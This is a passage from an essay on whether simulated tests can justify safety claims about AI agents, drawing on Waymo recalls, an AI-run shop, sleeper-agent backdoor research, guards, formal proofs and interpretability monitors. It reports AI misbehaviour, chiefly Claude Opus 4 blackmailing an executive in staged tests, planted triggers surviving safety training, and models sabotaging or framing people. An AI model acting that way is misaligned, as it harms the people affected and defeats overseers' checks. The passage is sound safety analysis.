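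The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A car stopped when an officer told it to. Then passing traffic hid the officer, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A simulation would expose this fault only if something blocked the car's view of the officer at the wrong moment, and the published accounts don't mention whether any test included that. AutoSpies reports that the recall became public late partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. If so, the problem may have been partly a missing specification, not only a missing test. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

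Another investigation concerns a situation that Waymo's test set does include in some form. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo struck the child, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car should have been driving more cautiously, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Because Waymo's collision avoidance tests start with another road user's surprising move, a car could pass them and still approach a school too fast.

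### What the record means for the safety argument

The low crash rate is good evidence for one claim in the argument, that the cars would injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. It is weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. Waymo predicts a collision rate before each release but doesn't publish the prediction, so nobody outside the company can compare it with what happened. A simulator that exaggerated some dangers and missed others could have led to the same low crash rate. The rate also combines many releases, so a bad one that lasts two months hardly affects it.

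An average can hide a fault like the school-bus one almost completely. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so the 12 citations in the nine weeks before the repair reached every car amount to one per 1.5 million miles. If one in every 1,000 such passes hit a child, that would add 0.2 injury crashes to about 185 over 271 million miles. A parent at the bus stop cares instead about the risk each time a car meets a stopped bus. The absence of collisions isn't very reassuring about that risk, because twelve passes without a collision would only limit the chance of one per pass to 22%, even if the passes were independent.

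The specific failures are therefore evidence that the tests missed some important situations, that the cars sometimes broke traffic law, and, most seriously, that some repairs did not work. They do not count against the claim that the crash rate supports. Developers should expect a first failure in a strange situation, even after good testing. A second failure after the repair is harder to excuse, because the developer already knew what to simulate. This happened twice on freeways, in May after the April restrictions and in the autumn after the June update.

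Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human driver. It has a commercial reason to say so, since it has far more driverless miles than most competitors, but its recalls support the claim. If some faults only appear then, the argument for releasing the cars has to rest partly on how quickly the company notices a fault and limits the damage. For the school buses, Waymo's monitoring caught a case within about a week of wide release, and the full repair took eight more weeks. For the floods, Waymo restricted the cars on the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling, even though the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

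### Fighter pilots and shopkeepers

Outside driving, few developers have published results for the same kind of agent both in simulation and after deployment. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which an AI pilot won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. Other agents trained in simulation began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in December 2022. DARPA reported no major problems on those first flights, but it did find some differences from the simulated results. Over 21 flights, up to September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. By the end the agents were flying against a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won, so the results can't be compared with those of the simulated contest.

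A more direct comparison comes from a model that ran both a simulated business and a real one. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business in which a language model orders stock, sets prices and tries to make a profit, starting with $500. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 finished with about $1,570 on average. In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had the same model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

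The main reason is easier to find than in Waymo's recalls. The simulation had no customers who bargained, and they caused much of the trouble in the real shop. In the simulation, a formula decided how many items customers bought, based on things like the price, the weather and the day of the week. Real customers could write to the shopkeeper, and they talked it into discounts and free items. They also asked for tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree, a weakness that a demand formula could not exploit. The size of the difference means little, because the real shop was a single one-month run and some of the simulated businesses lost money too.

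## Can simulation justify claims about behaviour nobody specified?

The profits in Andon Labs' simulation are evidence of what the model earns on average when a formula decides demand, but not of how it treats people who ask for discounts.

### Three kinds of claim

Developers use simulated tests to support three kinds of claim, and each kind needs different premises. The two-aircraft controller gives an example of each:

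| Kind of claim | Example | Premises it needs besides the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The aircraft come within 5 miles of each other in fewer than 5% of runs with this mix of traffic | Real use has the same mix, the simulator and oracle are accurate enough, and the agent has not changed |
| Bounded harm | In this sector, the aircraft never come within 5 miles while pilots respond within 15 seconds | A program can recognise the harm and the edge of the domain, and an independent check can always prevent the harm |
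| Universal | The controller never endangers an aircraft, whatever the situation | Something connects the situations that testers tried with all the ones they didn't |

A failure-rate claim requires the least knowledge of the agent. If testers draw runs at random from the conditions of use, the statistical limits on the failure rate hold for any policy. But the claim allows some failures and doesn't identify them.

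### Limiting one harm with a guard

A bounded-harm claim can be much stronger, because part of the argument is about a program that engineers wrote. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). The guard keeps the system inside a "viability domain", a region of operation where it stays safe. Engineers protect nuclear reactors this way by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking every detail of the core's behaviour.

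For the two aircraft, engineers would first work out a region in which every situation has at least one instruction that keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart until the next radar update and leaves them inside the region, for any wind and any pilot delay within stated limits. Before each instruction goes out, the guard checks whether it would do the same. If so, the guard lets it through. Otherwise, the guard sends the instruction that is known to work. Aircraft that start inside the region are therefore still inside it after six seconds, after twelve, and so on.

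The agent's policy appears nowhere in that reasoning, so the result holds even for a badly trained agent. What can still go wrong is that a pilot responds too late, the radar gives a false position, or the aircraft enter the sector already too close. Therefore:

rate of harm ≤ rate of runs in which one of the guard's assumptions fails

If an assumption fails in one run in 10,000, the aircraft will come too close in at most one run in 10,000. The true rate may be lower, because the agent would also have to give a bad instruction at the wrong moment. If the two failures were independent, their rates could be multiplied, and an agent that gives a bad instruction in one run in 100 would cause one loss of separation in a million runs. But they may not be independent, because an agent that trained with the guard switched on may have learned to fly close to the edge of the region and rely on being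 corrected. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same warning about backup systems in general.

Simulation is useful here for measuring how often the assumptions fail and how often the guard has to intervene, and it doesn't have to predict everything the agent might do. The method works only if a program can recognise the harm and a safe instruction is always available. Finding the region is also much harder for 30 aircraft than for two.

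### Policies that agree on every test

Test results alone cannot prove a universal claim. Suppose the two-aircraft controller acts well in tests of a million of its ten billion possible input combinations. Another policy could choose the same actions in all of those tests but steer the aircraft towards each other for one of the 9,999,000,000 untested combinations. Both policies would pass, because the verdict depends only on the test results, but it would be wrong for the second. With five actions to choose from, the number of policies that match the controller on every test has about seven billion digits.

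A clean test record is what one would expect both from a safe agent and from an agent that is safe except after some trigger that nobody tried. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't show which is true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to belief in a claim and whether it also supports a rival claim.

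Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often bad situations come up, but it can't show that there are none, which a universal claim requires. Their frequency can also change. For example, a phrase that appears in one of ten million ordinary requests could appear in every request from someone who has discovered that it triggers bad behaviour.

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built language models of this kind, which they called sleeper agents. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training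 sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on testers' prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one.

Those models were weak by today's standards, and the researchers planted the trigger on purpose. The experiment therefore showed that such a policy can exist and survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used no planted trigger. It trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models that received identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which Spec the earlier documents had discussed, so the examples of good behaviour in that training did not determine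 what the models learned from them.

### Pilots and ordinary software

Tests alone can't prove a universal claim about a pilot or a conventional autopilot either, since each has passed only a limited number of them. But examiners deciding whether to trust a pilot or an autopilot also know a good deal besides the test results, and they can use it to tell which untested situations resemble the tested ones.

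Testers of ordinary software learn much of what they know by reading the code, which is why a tester of the A320's landing rule could extrapolate from a few weights to the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such reasoning as a step from a measured claim, such as "a certain kind of test found no errors", to a useful one, such as "the program has no unreachable code". A theory of that kind of test has to justify the step. The approach has a good record. According to them, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, as with the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft after a single sensor failed.

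Code can also contain a hidden trigger. Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. The cars passed the official tests for years, until measurements on real roads revealed their higher emissions. But once investigators suspected a trigger, they could look for the instructions that implemented it.

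Examiners can't directly inspect how a pilot makes decisions, so they rely on what people have in common. They know which skills carry over from one airport to another, how tiredness affects judgement, and that almost every pilot wants to land safely. But this knowledge doesn't justify a claim about every pilot. In March 2015, a qualified Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines put two pilots on the flight deck, limit each to certain types of aircraft, and keep re-examining them, rather than depend on a claim that no pilot will ever do such a thing.

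How much is known about a learned agent depends on the agent. The two-aircraft controller receives ten numbers, none of which is the date, so it can't behave differently because the year is 2024. A language model's input can contain almost anything, and examiners don't have long experience with minds like it. A mistake also does more harm, because every copy of a model has the same weakness, whereas one pilot's odd weakness affects one flight deck at a time. According to OpenAI, a central research question is how well measurements of alignment generalise to unfamiliar situations.

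### How far does training carry over?

Anthropic had a chance to study this after Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in its tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 and checked whether the improvement carried over to other situations. Their main score was the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of staged test, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

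| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with replies that also reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the tests. The user faced the dilemma, and the model only discussed it, with no tools to misuse. Training on this data still produced test results as good as training on 28 times as much data made to resemble the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the tests improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that the training had not targeted.

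Two released models, neither with a planted trigger, are a clearer example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, had a blackmail rate close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not, scored zero on the same family of tests. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail scores would have thought them equally safe.

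Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases that resemble the test, because this hides misalignment from the developer without removing much of it. Readers of a safety case therefore can't interpret a test score without knowing what the model trained on. A score of 0% is better evidence when the tests were unlike anything in training.

The researchers think Claude 4 blackmailed people because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In their view, when the model was given tools and a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution,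 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In one comparison, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not designed to target blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The quality of the explanations seems to matter. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. But they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they say that Opus 4.5's perfect score doesn't guarantee safety.

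Later evidence is mixed. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

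These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their agents had a clear target, whereas shaping a whole character is a much vaguer goal. But none of this work provides a rule for predicting, before testing, which training will carry over to which situations. With such a rule, developers could reason about untested behaviour in learned agents, as they can for ordinary software by reading its code. For now, they have a growing collection of examples, which can justify more or less confidence in a model but can't rule out any behaviour.

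### Safe use instead of safe AI

Many safety engineers would respond by avoiding universal claims. They would limit the conditions in which the agent works, put guards around it, monitor it in service and revise the safety case when something changes. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby complain that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should have moved the other way.

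Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) argues that engineers traditionally need a nearly complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. It considers this infeasible for machine learning, so the design has to make safety depend on something else. Random tests and red-teaming treat the agent as a black box, and Bloomfield and Rushby think they give very low confidence. In early 2025 they wrote that the company and government safety frameworks they had examined relied on such tests and on adjusting the model, and didn't mention guards. That is less true now. OpenAI, for example, relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring during research.

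They also say that a safety argument should be accepted only if its conclusion is "indefeasible", meaning that the people judging it can't think of new information that would change their minds. No universal claim about a language model could meet that standard on test results alone, because the judges could easily think of a trigger that nobody tried.

This approach is weakest for general-purpose agents. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where a result is hard to produce but simpler to check. A guard can easily check the distance between two aircraft, but one that could tell whether a long piece of safety research contains a deliberate flaw might have to be as capable, and as poorly understood, as the agent. Limiting the domain is also difficult when users can ask for anything. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where it will eventually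 be used, and suggest working through representative uses in detail. Revising the safety case after deployment works only if someone notices a failure while there is still time to recover from it. Waymo could repair its school-bus fault after 12 citations, but some failures, such as the theft of a secret, can't be undone.

Where no guard can check the result, the argument has to be about the agent's own tendencies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what that would take for honesty. The developer trains the agent in debates, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and goes on training it during deployment. The safety case then has to establish four claims:

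- The agent has become good at debating.
- Doing well in debates implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Simulated debates could supply evidence for the first of these. The next two are about situations outside the tests, and the case would not be convincing until someone solved the open research problems the sketch lists. Even then, the claim would not be universal, because "mostly" allows for errors.

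### Does safety engineering need a theory of agents?

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that such research problems are unavoidable. Long is a doctoral student among York's safety engineers and accepts their methods in general, but thinks that applying them to a highly capable AI system raises unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations. This field studies what it means for something to be an agent, to have goals, and to reason about a world that it is itself part of.

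One of the first steps in a safety case, drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, shows how this might happen. Long explains that engineers who draw it too tightly leave out risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for things they can't control. For the hospital shuttle, the boundary encloses the vehicle and its support staff. But a language-model agent can write a program, start it on a rented server and leave it running. Engineers would have to decide whether that program is part of the system, and they might not know it exists. The operating domain has a similar problem, because it describes the surroundings in advance and a capable agent can change them.

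*Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* draws on the same field, and its author doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed to be formally verifiable, or could do so in time to introduce advanced AI safely.

The best objection to Long is that engineers often make things safe without a theory of how they work inside. Building the guard for the two aircraft requires understanding aircraft, wind and radar, but no theory of a trained policy's goals. A theory of ideal agents might not help much, because someone would still have to show that a particular network satisfied its assumptions, which tests alone can't do. The objection is convincing where a guard can detect the harm. For claims about honesty or loyalty in unfamiliar situations, Long seems right that engineers lack a theory linking their measurements to the conclusions they want to draw.

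### A proof instead of a sample

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. These approaches have three components: a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, a world model, and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings, which people can write or a program can learn. The verifier checks a proof that the agent's actions will meet the specification in that model, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability.

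A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those nobody simulated, so it avoids the problem of policies that behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere. The guard for two aircraft is a small example of this approach.

A proof is only as reliable as its specification and world model. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. Suppose a proof assumes that pilots begin to turn within 15 seconds. If one takes 30, the aircraft get 4 miles closer in the extra time, which is most of the 5-mile separation the proof was supposed to guarantee.

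Bloomfield and Rushby regard guaranteed safe AI as an exception to the weak methods they criticise, but find in it only three of the eight steps they expect for a critical system: describing the environment, stating safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. They find no explicit place for analysing hazards, checking that the requirements deal with those hazards, or assembling the overall case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. The Warsaw accident supports their criticism, because a proof that the A320's software met its specification would have succeeded without preventing the accident.

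*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) argues that a self-driving car's model of its surroundings comes from learned perception, and that nobody can assure its accuracy. If developers can only test the world model they use to verify an agent, they have the same problem with the model as with the agent, because two world models may agree on every test and differ elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that might really happen. For example, engineers could build the model to allow pilots up to 60 seconds to respond. But as these allowances grow, the proof covers fewer situations, and if they are large enough, no aircraft could enter the sector. There may well be a useful compromise for air traffic. For an agent that gives people advice, it is far less clear what the specification and the world model would be.

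### Looking inside the agent

Interpretability research studies a network's internal workings, so it could distinguish between policies that behave the same in tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a rare hidden trigger. If ordinary tests never contain the trigger, passing them leaves the probability at 10%, because the model would pass either way. Suppose an interpretability tool finds 90% of such triggers and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%.

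Some evidence suggests that such tools can work. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the sleeper agents' internal activity and could tell almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave, without needing to know the trigger. But they cautioned that planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a tendency that arises by itself could look different. A figure like 90% can only come from cases where someone already knows the answer. If a tool finds all of 300 planted triggers, the sampling rule limits its miss rate to 1% for triggers planted in the same way, but that limit doesn't apply to other triggers.

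Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings are still imprecise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. The earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, some noisy enough to corrupt the result. The new version learns to discard most of that noise and filters out spurious concepts. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but when a reading leaves out a concept, the model may still be using it.

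To support a universal claim, researchers would have to account for everything in the network that could affect its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed for something close to this, but Lindsey reports that its priorities have shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

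The Anthropic team's new priorities include monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey considers this more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Such a monitor could guard against harms that are hard to recognise from the agent's actions, such as a deliberate flaw in a piece of research. Developers would have to measure how often the monitor misses these harms, and keep measuring as they retrain the agent, because the retrained agent may represent the same intention differently.
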